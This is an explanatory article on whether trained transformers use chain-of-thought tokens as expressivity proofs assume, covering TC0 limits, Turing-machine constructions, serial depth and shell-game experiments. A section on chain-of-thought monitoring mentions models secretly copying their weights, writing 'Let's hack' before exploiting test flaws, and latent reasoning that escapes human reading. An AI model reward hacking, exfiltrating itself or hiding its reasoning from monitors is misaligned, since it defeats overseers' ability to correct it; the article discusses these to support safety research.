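# Do trained language models use chain-of-thought tokens the way the expressivity proofs require?

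## Why intermediate tokens could matter to a transformer

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. For example, a model asked to add a column of figures may write the running total line by line before it states the result. In the early 2020s, researchers found that models do better on hard questions when they write such a chain, and developers have since made the practice routine. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write a long chain before answering. They usually train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and makes them more likely.

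Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Theorists have proved that a transformer that writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, can solve problems that it could not solve by answering at once. In the proofs, each piece of that text stores the result of one step. Only experiments can show whether trained models use their chains of thought this way.

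### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out the standard description, in which the network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, attention lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions, weighted by relevance, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the top layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a new token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

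Within a forward pass, the network computes each layer's vectors from those of the layer below, so layer 5 depends on layer 4 and never on layer 6. Models that generate text also mask the future, so each position receives nothing from later positions. On a diagram with the layers stacked upwards and the text running to the right, hidden information can therefore move only up or to the right (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*). Each move to the right also takes the information up a layer, because attention at one layer draws on the layer below.

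Suppose layer 20 of a 40-layer network computes an intermediate result, say the number 4, at some position. Only layers 21 to 40 can use it, at that position and all later ones. If the result emerges only at layer 40, no layers are left to use it. But the network can write "4" as its next token. That token is the input to the next pass, where all 40 layers can use it. A chain of a thousand tokens links a thousand passes in sequence, while a longer question by itself lets the network do more computation in parallel but adds no layers.

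*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a transformer generating text to a person in a room with a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word, so anything they work out in one interval and need in the next has to go on the board. Real systems also keep a cache of vectors from earlier passes, but the comparison still holds because the cache only saves recomputing what the tokens already determine. Each word adds little information to the board. A token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 entries, a typical size today, can carry about 17 bits, whereas the vector used to choose it contains thousands of numbers.

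### Counting votes and following a ball

How much a chain of thought can add depends on the kind of work a problem requires. Some problems suit parallel computation, such as counting the votes in an election between two candidates. A town can give each clerk a pile of ballots, and no clerk needs to know the others' counts. A little adding at the end gives the result. More ballots require more clerks but hardly any more time.

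In the shell game, by contrast, a conjurer hides a ball under one of several identical cups and then swaps the cups two at a time. Whether the seventh swap moves the ball depends on where the sixth left it, so an onlooker has to follow the swaps in order and remember where the ball is after each one. This is serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the step before, so the steps cannot run in parallel.

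Helpers can speed up the shell game somewhat. One can work out the combined effect of swaps one and two on all the cups, without knowing where the ball is, while another does the same for swaps three and four. Other helpers then merge pairs into fours and fours into eights. Sixteen swaps take four rounds of merging, and a million take about twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but a network with a fixed number of layers has a fixed number of rounds. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) states that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of the sequence length for shuffles of five elements.

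*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem parallel if the number of rounds it needs grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the input size, so the shell game counts as parallel. Work on chains of thought mostly uses a stricter definition, under which a problem is parallel only if a fixed number of rounds is enough for inputs of any size, because a forward pass has a fixed number of rounds.

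People can easily misjudge whether a task has to be done step by step. With two cups, the shell game is no harder than a vote count, since the ball's final place depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, proved the general problem hard for five or more identical objects, but there may be shortcuts with three or four. Addition is less sequential than it looks, since computer engineers have long had circuits that find all the carries at once. It looks sequential because people add on paper one column at a time, as they would for the sum of two 20-digit numbers that Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (2024) uses to introduce the subject.

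The five-cup game matters because many other tasks contain the same problem. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) finds it in following the moves of a chess game, evaluating a computer program and tracking the people and things in a story. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) adds that any other task in this family can be converted into tracking five or more shuffled objects.

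### TC0, the limit on one pass

The complexity class TC0 describes what a fixed number of rounds can do. It is defined using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each combine some incoming bits (zeros and ones) into one outgoing bit. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when the depth stays constant as the input grows, the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length, and majority gates are allowed. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. One such gate can decide a vote of any size, so the vote count is in TC0. Most complexity theorists believe an unproven conjecture which implies that the five-cup shell game is outside TC0.

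A transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 when it answers in one forward pass, whatever its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

This limit concerns how serial computation grows with the length of the text, and a single pass can still do a good deal of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimated the longest sequence of elementary operations that Google's open Gemma 3 models can perform in one pass. At the maximum text length, their upper bound was 4,490 operations for the smallest model they considered and 11,662 for the largest. The bound grows very slowly with length, and doubling the text adds only 20 operations for the largest model. A big model may therefore track the ball through a short shuffle without writing intermediate steps, but lose it in a long one. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues caution that such limits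 describe the worst case. A problem can be serial in general even if most instances that come up in practice can be solved quickly, or approximated well enough.

### What a proof leaves open

The expressivity proofs in favour of chains each construct weights that let a transformer carry out a given computation, at roughly one step per token. A real model's weights come instead from gradient descent, which starts from random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to improve the model's score. During pretraining, the score measures how well the model predicts the next token of human text. During reinforcement learning, it usually measures whether the final answer was right. Neither objective requires a token in the chain to hold the result of a step. A model can learn to write text that looks like step-by-step working because its training text contained a lot of it.

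Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) make this reservation themselves in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, which contains some of the central proofs. Their limits on what transformers can do apply to trained models, because a limit that holds for all weights holds for the weights that training finds. But their constructions show only that some weights use the chain well, which does not imply that training leads to those weights.

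A model's failure to solve a task without a chain does not show that the task needs one. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to answer without a chain on a task that combines certain rearrangements of four objects with a five-position dial. Constant-depth circuits can solve this task perfectly, but on sequences of 128 moves the trained models got a quarter of the answers right. A model would get the same score by solving the part of the problem that counting can settle and guessing the rest. He, Fan and colleagues conclude that training does not find the circuit, though the networks had only four layers and may also have been too small to contain it.

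Newer theoretical work studies when training does find step-by-step solutions. Examples are *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) and *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026). No such theorem exists, however, for models trained on vast amounts of mixed text, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between the formal results and real trained models a central challenge for the field. The question is then whether the tokens in a trained model's chain carry intermediate results that later passes use, as they do in the constructions, or whether the model reaches its correct answer by some other route.

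### Necessity, dependence and record

People who say that a model "uses" its chain may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the chain is necessary for the task. This depends only on the task and the architecture, so it holds for every set of weights. For example, if the standard conjecture is right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-cup game for shuffles of every length without writing intermediate tokens.

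They may mean that the model's answer depends on the chain. Whether it does can vary by model and task, and an experimenter can test it by changing the chain. Suppose a model follows the game in writing and notes "the ball is under cup 2" after the tenth swap. The experimenter changes the 2 to a 5 and lets the model continue. If the final answer changes to the one that follows from cup 5, that token was load-bearing, meaning that the answer causally depended on its content.

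Or they may mean that the chain records the steps of a procedure a reader would recognize. For example, if a chain lists the ball's position after every swap, anyone who knows the game can check it line by line.

A task can require a chain of thought even when a particular model's answers don't depend on the chain it writes. A weak model may write a page of fluent commentary on a long shuffle and then name cup 3, whatever the page contains. It will be right only the one time in five when the ball happens to be under cup 3. But if a model does better on the task than any single pass could, its answers must depend on what it wrote. A theorem by He and colleagues formalizes this inference, and they point out that it does not require the chain to be "faithful or human-readable".

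A model can thus depend on its chain of thought even when the chain contains nothing a reader would recognize. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each number follows by a fixed rule from all those before it. A program that writes the numbers one by one, and reads them back to compute the next, depends entirely on what it has written. If the program adds 10 to each number before writing it and subtracts 10 after reading it, the written sequence becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program works as well as before, but a reader who takes the numbers at face value will misunderstand every one of them. Even the original sequence shows only the result of each step, not the multiplications and additions that produced it.

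A model may also depend on intermediate tokens that it does not need. For example, it may keep a running tally of votes and rely on it, even though it could have counted them in one pass. A chain may also be readable even though the answer does not depend on it, as when it sets out a sound procedure for an answer the model had already chosen on other grounds.

### Why it matters which claim holds

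Much of the interest in these distinctions comes from AI safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, recommends that developers monitor chains for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Part of the argument is that the most dangerous things an AI system might do, such as copying its own weights to an outside server unnoticed, probably take long planning, and that in a transformer any sufficiently long series of steps has to pass through the chain. If so, the plan leaves a trace in tokens that the model's actions depend on.

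A monitor can read the trace only if the tokens also mean what they appear to mean, which the architecture does not ensure. Korbak and colleagues expect this to hold for current models because pretraining on human text strongly inclines them to use words as people do, but they warn that further reinforcement learning might weaken this tendency. They also distinguish the need to think out loud from a propensity to do so. A propensity can expose misbehaviour too, but a model could lose it without losing any ability. Monitors have already caught models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how many such cases were caught because the models needed to reason out loud rather than because they had a propensity to.

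## How the proofs use each token, and what they predict

In the constructions, each token in a chain has a specific function. If trained models use their tokens the same way, we can predict the results of certain experiments. A second group of theorems sets limits that hold for every transformer, whatever its weights, so the predictions that follow from them do not depend on any particular construction.

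### Simulating a Turing machine with a chain

A Turing machine is a simplified mathematical model of a computer that can run any algorithm an ordinary computer can. It has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head positioned over one cell, and a current state from a fixed list. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under its head and applies the rule for that symbol and state. The rule specifies the next state, the symbol to write in the cell, and which way to move the head.

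Merrill and Sabharwal show how to build, for any Turing machine, a transformer that carries out one of the machine's steps with each token it writes. The token records what the machine's rule determines: the new state, the symbol written and the movement of the head. For example, a machine can add 1 to the binary number 1011 by starting at the rightmost digit in a state called "carry". As long as it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left. When it reads a 0, it writes a 1 and stops. The chain for this run has three tokens: "carry, 0, left", "carry, 0, left" and "stop, 1, left". The transformer then writes out the result, 1100.

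The tokens record only changes to the tape, so each forward pass has to work out from the chain which symbol is now under the head. It does this in four stages:

1. Attention averages the movements in the earlier tokens, counting a move to the right as +1 and a move to the left as −1. Attention produces averages rather than sums, so if the head is at cell 4 after 10 tokens, the result is 4/10.
2. The pass compares this position with the head's position at every earlier step. The same cell corresponds to different fractions at different times, such as 4/10 and 4/16. But the pairs (4/10, 1/10) and (4/16, 1/16) have the same proportions, and the normalization inside a transformer can rescale both to the same vector. Merrill and Sabharwal call this device the layer-norm hash. It lets attention pick out the most recent step at which the head was at cell 4.
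3. Attention copies the symbol that the machine wrote at that step. If the head has never been there before, the cell is blank or still holds a symbol of the original question.
4. The last token contains the current state. The feed-forward network looks up the rule for this state and symbol, and the transformer writes the next token.

Suppose the head returns at step 40 to a cell it last visited at step 12. Token 40 then depends on the state in token 39, the symbol in token 12, and the head's position, which depends on the movements in all earlier tokens. If an experimenter changed the symbol in token 12, steps 13 to 39 would not change and the error would first appear at step 40.

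Merrill and Sabharwal have to idealize the transformer a little. In their version, attention divides all its weight equally among the best-matching positions, and numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. They also use a slightly generalized form of normalization and a mask that hides each position from itself.

### How long the chain has to be

The simulation shows that a chain of *t* tokens is enough for anything a Turing machine can do in *t* steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove upper limits on what a chain can add. For a question of *n* tokens, a Turing machine can reproduce whatever a transformer does with *t* chain tokens, using memory of about *t* + log *n* and time of about *t*² + *n*², ignoring logarithmic factors in the time.

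A chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, such as 10 tokens for a question of 1,000, adds little to what a transformer can solve. With such a chain, the transformer can solve only problems that need at most a logarithmic amount of memory, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem that the chain would help with. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple argument that, under its assumptions, the chain adds nothing. Ten true-or-false tokens can form only 1,024 different chains. A parallel circuit can test all of them at once, checking that each token is the one the network would have written after the tokens before it, and answer from the only chain that passes. This doesn't work with 1,000 tokens because there are far too many possible chains.

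If the chain is as long as the question, which has *n* tokens, the transformer can run any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. This covers the five-cup shell game. A chain of about *n*² tokens is enough to tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. If the chain may grow as any polynomial in *n*, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

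Li and colleagues use a circuit in place of the Turing machine. Their transformer writes one token per gate, recording the gate's output as true or false. The position encoding, the vector that marks each place in the text, specifies the type of the next gate and where to find its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the feed-forward network combines them and the transformer writes the result. A chain of *T* tokens can therefore evaluate a circuit of *T* gates, however deep the circuit is. Li and colleagues point out that writing a value back into the input resets its depth to zero, as the "4" did in the earlier 40-layer example.

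A chain of this kind would look like "true, false, false, true". Later passes depend on the tokens, but a reader without the wiring diagram could not tell what the model was computing. So only some of the constructions produce chains that a reader could follow.

Real models calculate with less precision than most of these proofs assume. Li and colleagues note that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, cannot represent any number between 256 and 258, so a model that uses it cannot average exactly over 257 tokens. That would disrupt the first stage of Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, avoid the problem with a construction that uses ordinary attention and rounds its numbers the way real models do. However, their network needs more layers and wider vectors to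 run longer computations. Both grow with the logarithm of the maximum number of steps, so doubling that maximum adds only a fixed amount. They calculate that bfloat16 would be precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

Their chain still has one token for each step of the Turing machine, but at regular intervals the transformer also writes the head's position as a binary number. Later passes start from the latest record and add the few movements since then, which takes one layer per movement. The earlier tokens already determine the position, so the record adds no information, but it lets the network avoid a calculation it cannot do precisely. A trained model that keeps restating its intermediate results might benefit in the same way.

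Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether depth or precision limits performance by training small transformers to imitate a search algorithm for Sudoku puzzles. Six-layer models did badly on puzzles that needed chains of close to 16,000 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This supports their version over the older one, though only for one task.

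All these constructions show that a chain of a certain length is enough. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain lengths for a variety of algorithmic problems, and these match the shortest known chains up to logarithmic factors. The results apply to hard attention, an idealization in which attention selects positions outright instead of spreading its weight over all of them. One of the problems is parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. He and colleagues cite the paper for the result that, when attention selects a single position, the chain for parity must grow in proportion to the string's length.

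But this minimum depends on the type of attention. A transformer that can average precisely over all positions can count the ones in a single pass, so it needs no chain for parity. For the five-cup game with realistic attention, no one has proved a minimum of this kind. He and colleagues conjecture that the chain must grow at least as fast as *n*/log *n*, where *n* is the number of shuffles. The argument about trying every chain at once gives a much weaker bound, that the chain must grow faster than log *n*.

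### Six swaps, worked in full

The shell game is the simplest example of how a chain works, because it needs no tape. Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in places 1 to 5. The transformer reads a list of six swaps and has to give the final order. It writes the current order after each swap.

| Swap | Places that change over | Order that the transformer writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
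| 2 | 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | E C D B A |
| 6 | 1 and 4 | B C D E A |

Five cups can stand in 120 orders, so a vocabulary of 120 tokens can give each order its own token. In the pass that writes the fourth order, the latest input is the token for C E D A B. The chain has three tokens so far, so attention retrieves the fourth swap from the question. The feed-forward network then looks up the result in a table of 1,200 entries, one for each combination of the 120 orders and ten possible swaps, and the transformer writes the token for E C D A B. The work per pass doesn't grow with the number of swaps, so the six-hundredth would take no more than the fourth.

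This pass doesn't use the first three swaps, because the latest token already contains their combined effect. Suppose an experimenter changes the third order from C E D A B to C E D B A and lets the transformer continue. It will write E C D B A, then E C D A B, then A C D E B. The final answer has A and B the wrong way round, the same error the experimenter introduced.

### The limits that hold for every transformer

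A trained model doesn't have to work like this. He et al. therefore ask what a transformer can do without the content of its chain, however it was trained.

They define a task's ceiling, or single-pass ceiling, as the best accuracy that any circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reach. The same depth limit and polynomial size limit must apply to questions of every length. Otherwise the ceiling would always be 100%, because a large enough circuit could store all the answers for any one length.

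The ceiling is an average over questions, so it depends on how the questions are chosen. With random shuffles of five cups, a blind guess at the final order is right one time in 120. A constant-depth circuit can do twice as well by counting the odd shuffles, which are those that amount to an odd number of swaps. The count rules out half of the possible orders, so the ceiling is 1 in 60. If the puzzle contains only even shuffles, the cups can reach only 60 orders and the count gives no information, so the ceiling is still 1 in 60 but is now the same as guessing. He et al. call such a task maximally serial. If instead almost every question has at most three shuffles that move any cups, one pass can pick those out and combine them. The ceiling is then close to 100%, even though the hardest questions are as hard as before.

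The theorems all rest on the observation that a forward pass is a circuit of constant depth, and that running a fixed number of passes one after another keeps the total depth constant. Any procedure that runs the network, say, five times therefore stays at or below the ceiling.

The Necessity theorem concerns erasing the chain. Suppose a model writes a long chain, and an experimenter replaces it with dots or a copy of the question before the model answers. Although the model ran many passes to write the chain, its answer now depends only on the question and the replacement text, which a fixed number of passes can process, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. If the model always solved the even-shuffle task with its chain, its accuracy must fall to about 1 in 60.

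The Depth theorem limits how closely a constant-depth procedure, one with a fixed number of parallel rounds, can reproduce a model's chains from the question alone. Suppose an experimenter replaced the model's chains with ones written by such a procedure. This counts as erasing the chain, because the new text does not depend on the old, so the accuracy would be at most the ceiling. But if the two sets of chains were nearly the same, the accuracy would barely change. He and colleagues measure the difference between the two sets on a scale from 0, when the procedure writes each chain with the same probability as the model, to 1, when the sets have no chains in common. This difference must be at least as large as the gap between the model's accuracy and the ceiling. If a model gets 90% on the even-shuffle task, the difference is at least 0.88, so no constant-depth procedure can come close to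 writing that model's chains.

The Locality theorem concerns the final answer. Once the chain ends, the model needs only one more pass to answer, or a few if the answer is several tokens long. So a constant-depth circuit can compute the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does. Any serial work that doesn't fit into those last passes has to happen in the chain.

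He and colleagues also describe two transformers that write identical chains and always answer correctly. Shuffling the chain's tokens leaves one with perfect accuracy but reduces the other to roughly chance, because the second returns a fixed answer whenever its chain is not in the expected form, even if the chain still contains the answer. A drop in accuracy after such an edit may therefore reveal only how the last pass reads the chain. Erasing the tokens leaves nothing to read, and on a maximally serial task every successful model must then lose accuracy. But on a task with an unknown ceiling, some of the drop could come from a last pass that handles dots badly.

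None of the three theorems depends on an unproven conjecture. They assume only a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. He and colleagues rely on a conjecture when they claim that a particular task has a low ceiling. The conjecture is that constant-depth circuits cannot solve every problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows logarithmically. The five-cup game is among the hardest problems in NC1, so constant-depth circuits that could solve it could solve the whole class. If the conjecture is true, they cannot solve the game. He and colleagues use a slightly stronger form, in which the circuits fail at every sufficiently large length. The usual form guarantees failure only at infinitely many lengths, and the same results would then hold at those lengths.

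The conjecture implies only that a constant-depth circuit fails on some sequences of shuffles, but He and colleagues need to show that it does no better than guessing on average. Suppose a circuit had a slight advantage on random sequences of even shuffles. One could disguise any sequence as a random one by inserting a random shuffle and its reversal between consecutive instructions and merging each with the instruction next to it. A simple correction would turn the answer for the disguised sequence into the answer for the original. Running the circuit on many disguised copies at once and comparing the results would then solve every sequence in constant depth, contradicting the conjecture.

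A version of this limit can be proved without any conjecture. If a network's numerical precision stays constant as the text grows, a single pass cannot count reliably over long texts. A theorem about circuits then caps its accuracy on parity at practically one half, the same as guessing.

### Five predictions

These results suggest five predictions about trained models. A failed prediction means different things depending on which results it comes from. If it follows from the upper bound on a single pass, there must be a mistake in the experiment, the estimate of the ceiling or the conjecture. If it follows only from a construction, the model is using its chain in some other way.

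On a task with a low ceiling, the upper bound implies that the content of the chain should matter, since by the Necessity theorem a successful model must lose its advantage when someone erases the chain. But the theorem does not identify which tokens matter. A model could write every result three times and use the majority result, in which case a single edit would not change its answer. Only the construction predicts that changing one order of the cups in the chain will produce the corresponding wrong answer.

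Chains should also get longer as a task requires more serial steps. The upper bound guarantees some growth, but the proofs for realistic attention so far show only that a chain for the five-cup game must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of shuffles. The constructions use about one token per step. A deep network might handle several shuffles in each pass, which would shorten its chain, but the chain would still grow in proportion to the length of the question. Natural language could make chains longer, because a trained model may need a whole sentence for a step that takes one token in the proofs.

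If the chain does serial work, the model must compute later tokens from earlier ones. The Depth theorem guarantees this in general terms, because a model that succeeds on a serial task cannot write its whole chain in a fixed number of parallel rounds. The construction is more specific, since each order in the cup example depends on the one just before it. A model could also solve the six swaps by writing the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, then of 3 and 4, then of 5 and 6, and then merging the three results. If an experimenter changed the first result, the next two would stay the same and the error would appear only in the merged result. This chain is just as consistent with the theorems, although it never shows the order of the cups partway through.

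The model should be unable to give the answer before it has done the serial work. An experimenter can test this by forced answering, which means cutting off the chain and making the model answer at once. The upper bound still applies at the beginning of the chain, because after a fixed number of tokens the model has run only a fixed number of passes. For later points, the prediction depends on the model's procedure. If a model tracks 200 shuffles in order and the experimenter stops it after 100, the last pass has to do the other 100. With later cutoffs, its answers should remain no better than guesses until the remaining shuffles are few enough to fit into one pass, and should improve quickly after that.

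The upper bound supports only part of the prediction that chains help most on serial tasks. Any accuracy above the ceiling must come from the chain, so a model that succeeds on a task with a low ceiling must gain from writing one. The theorems also allow chains to help on parallel tasks. Training may fail to find the parallel solution, as it did when He and colleagues trained small networks to rearrange four objects. Amiri and colleagues mention evidence that transformers need chains for parity and multiplication in practice, although both are in TC0. The constructions work for parallel tasks too, so a model could count votes one at a time in its chain. Predicting that chains won't help on parallel tasks requires assuming that training finds parallel solutions wherever they exist.

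### Short tasks and deep models

The bounds are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as questions keep getting longer and the network stays the same. They do not give the length at which a particular network will fail. None of the predictions that follow from the upper bound apply to a task short enough to fit into one pass.

A model may not need a chain to follow the five-cup game. Brösamle and Eckstein show that a transformer can run any finite automaton without one if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. It merges neighbouring steps in pairs, as the helpers did in the shell game. If each round of merging took only a layer or two, a model with several dozen layers would be deep enough for any shuffle that fits into its maximum text length. But training may not find such a solution. The best eight-layer network that He and colleagues trained without a chain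 could follow only about 110 moves.

Other serial problems are harder to compress. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. One example is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. For a problem like this, adding a few layers would not replace the chain of thought.

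The earlier figures for Gemma 3 are estimates of what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that can happen between two points where a person could interpret what the model is doing. In an ordinary transformer they count the tokens as interpretable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass. They measure that depth in elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that can run in parallel don't add to each other's depth. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add both pairs at once and then add the two results. By this method, a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of at most 9.

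Only 340 of the 11,662 operations in the bound for the largest Gemma 3 model depend on the length of the text. The rest come from the fixed stack of layers. The two middle-sized models have bounds of 6,206 and 8,754. A model with more parameters is not always deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a program that gives estimates about 28% too high, and it put a 91-billion-parameter model at 4,096 and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma at 11,268. The larger model was a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the network for each token.

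Each step counted in these figures is a single arithmetic operation, so one reasoning step, such as updating the order of five cups, would take many of them. The figures are also upper bounds. Depth is defined as that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network, but there is no practical way to find that circuit for a large model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead measure a circuit they can write down, and a shallower one may exist. Even the true depth would show only what the architecture allows, and a trained model may leave much of it unused.

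The estimates also depend on information moving up a layer whenever it moves to the right. In a recurrent network, each position can instead pass information to the next one within the same layer, so the longest hidden path grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. In a 40-layer recurrent network that reads 100,000 tokens, a path could have about 100,000 moves, compared with 40 in a transformer. Such a network could follow a long shuffle while it reads the question, without writing any intermediate orders.

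Some researchers have proposed transformers with a latent chain of thought, which feed the network's final vector back in as the next input instead of producing a token. If no one can interpret these vectors, the opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of latent steps. A model that stores such vectors in a memory it keeps between conversations could build on them indefinitely, so the number of layers and the length of the text would not limit its opaque serial depth.

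These designs still need serial steps. He and colleagues show that the Necessity and Depth theorems still hold when hidden vectors replace tokens. Erasing the vectors lowers accuracy to the ceiling, and a fixed number of latent steps cannot raise it. But the model can do its serial work without leaving any text for a person to read. It may also need fewer steps, because a vector can carry far more information than a token.

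## Small transformers trained on tasks of known serial structure

The predictions are easiest to test on small networks trained from scratch, because the experimenter can choose a task with known theoretical limits and control all the training data. Li and colleagues ran early experiments to accompany their proofs, training transformers of various depths on tasks that included shuffles of five objects, repeated squaring of a number and the evaluation of circuits. Writing out the intermediate results raised accuracy sharply, especially in networks with few layers. This fits the constructions, but a chain can also raise accuracy by making a task easier to learn.

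### Four word problems

He and colleagues trained networks on four word problems, two of which a single pass could solve in principle. Solving a word problem means finding the combined effect of a sequence of moves from a mathematical group. A group is a set of moves in which any two combine into another move in the set and every move can be undone.

S5 contains all 120 shuffles of five cups, and A5 contains only the 60 even ones. Z60 consists of the turns of a dial with 60 positions, so its word problem is addition that wraps around at 60. A4 × Z5 combines the four objects and the five-position dial from the earlier example, and it also has 60 moves.

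Some of the networks learned to write the running product before answering. The running product is the combined effect of all the moves so far, like the current order of the cups in the worked example. Other networks learned to answer in a single pass, but they also received the intermediate results during training. He and colleagues trained the network to give the correct running product at every position, a method called dense supervision that they took from Li and colleagues. One pass can give a separate answer for every opening stretch of the sequence because no position receives anything from later ones. Dense supervision provides the same information as a chain, but the network never reads the results back.

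The table compares the two kinds of network. The last column is for networks with four layers.

| Task | Guessing | Ceiling | With a chain, up to 128 moves | Chain erased | Trained without a chain, 128 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 60 | 100% | 1 in 60 | 1 in 60 |
| S5 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 60 | 100% | 1 in 120 | 1 in 60 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1 in 60 | 100% | 100% | 1 in 60 | 1 in 4 |
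| Z60 | 1 in 60 | 100% | 100% | 1 in 60 | 100% |

On A5, replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template reduced accuracy from 100% to between 1.48% and 1.88%. Random guessing would score 1.67% on average, and with 10,000 test questions, these results are within sampling error of that. He and colleagues conclude that all their results "meet what our theorems predict exactly".

The two tasks with a ceiling of 100% make this hard to accept. Erasing the chain reduced accuracy to chance on those tasks too, although the Necessity theorem is consistent with any result when the ceiling is 100%. On S5, accuracy fell to half the ceiling. The same happened on parity, where networks trained to write a chain got about 50% once it was erased, but networks trained without one got at least 99.7% in 15 of 18 runs.

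This is probably because the finished chain already ends with the answer, so the last pass only has to copy it. Training never required that pass to combine the moves itself. In an appendix, He and colleagues accept this explanation and attribute the drop on the easier tasks to the pass that reads the chain.

A drop to chance after erasing therefore does not show whether a task needs a chain. If the conjecture about constant-depth circuits is right, the drop on A5 was inevitable for long enough sequences, regardless of training. Training caused the drop on Z60. The experiment shows that the networks' answers depend on the content of their chains in all four tasks, including two that do not need a chain.

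The effect of shuffling a chain's tokens also depends on the chain's layout. He and colleagues trained some networks on chains that end with more than twice as many copies of the answer as there are moves. For sequences of 32 moves, shuffling the tokens of these chains left accuracy between 69% and 100%, depending on the architecture, while erasing them still reduced it to chance. A plain list of running products is not protected from shuffling in this way, because counting its tokens does not show which came last.

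He and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final answer and so leaves a network free to change what it writes. They trained four-layer networks on chains for 32 moves of A5, stopped well short of full accuracy, and then continued training with one of three reinforcement-learning algorithms. The networks ended with 70.9% to 80.4% accuracy, which fell to between 1.4% and 1.9% when the chain was erased.

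This is a limited test, because the networks could already write running products when reinforcement learning began, and a penalty kept them from moving far from that starting point. In an earlier run with fully trained networks, reinforcement learning had no effect because every attempt was right and earned the same reward. The experiment shows that a short period of reinforcement learning does not make an existing chain unnecessary. It does not show what kind of chain a network would develop from rewards alone.

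### How far a single pass gets

He and colleagues measured how many moves of A5 the networks without a chain could follow before accuracy on the running product fell below 90%. Two-layer networks followed about 8 moves, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. These numbers hardly changed with the length of the whole sequence.

Doubling the layers almost quadrupled the reach, which is between what two possible mechanisms would produce. If each layer applied a fixed number of moves, the reach would only double. If each layer instead merged neighbouring stretches, the reach would grow exponentially with depth, and doubling the layers would take it from 8 to 64. However, there are only three data points, and longer training might change them.

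*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* gives direct evidence of merging. The researchers took small pretrained language models, mainly one called Pythia-160M, and trained them further on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. They too used the running result as the target at every position. They then considered four procedures that a network might use within a pass:

- It could apply the moves one at a time, one per layer.
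- It could use a method that takes the same number of layers for any length. Such a method exists for three objects, where it is enough to count two kinds of move.
- It could merge neighbouring stretches from layer to layer, as the helpers did in the shell game.
- It could first work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even and find the rest by merging.

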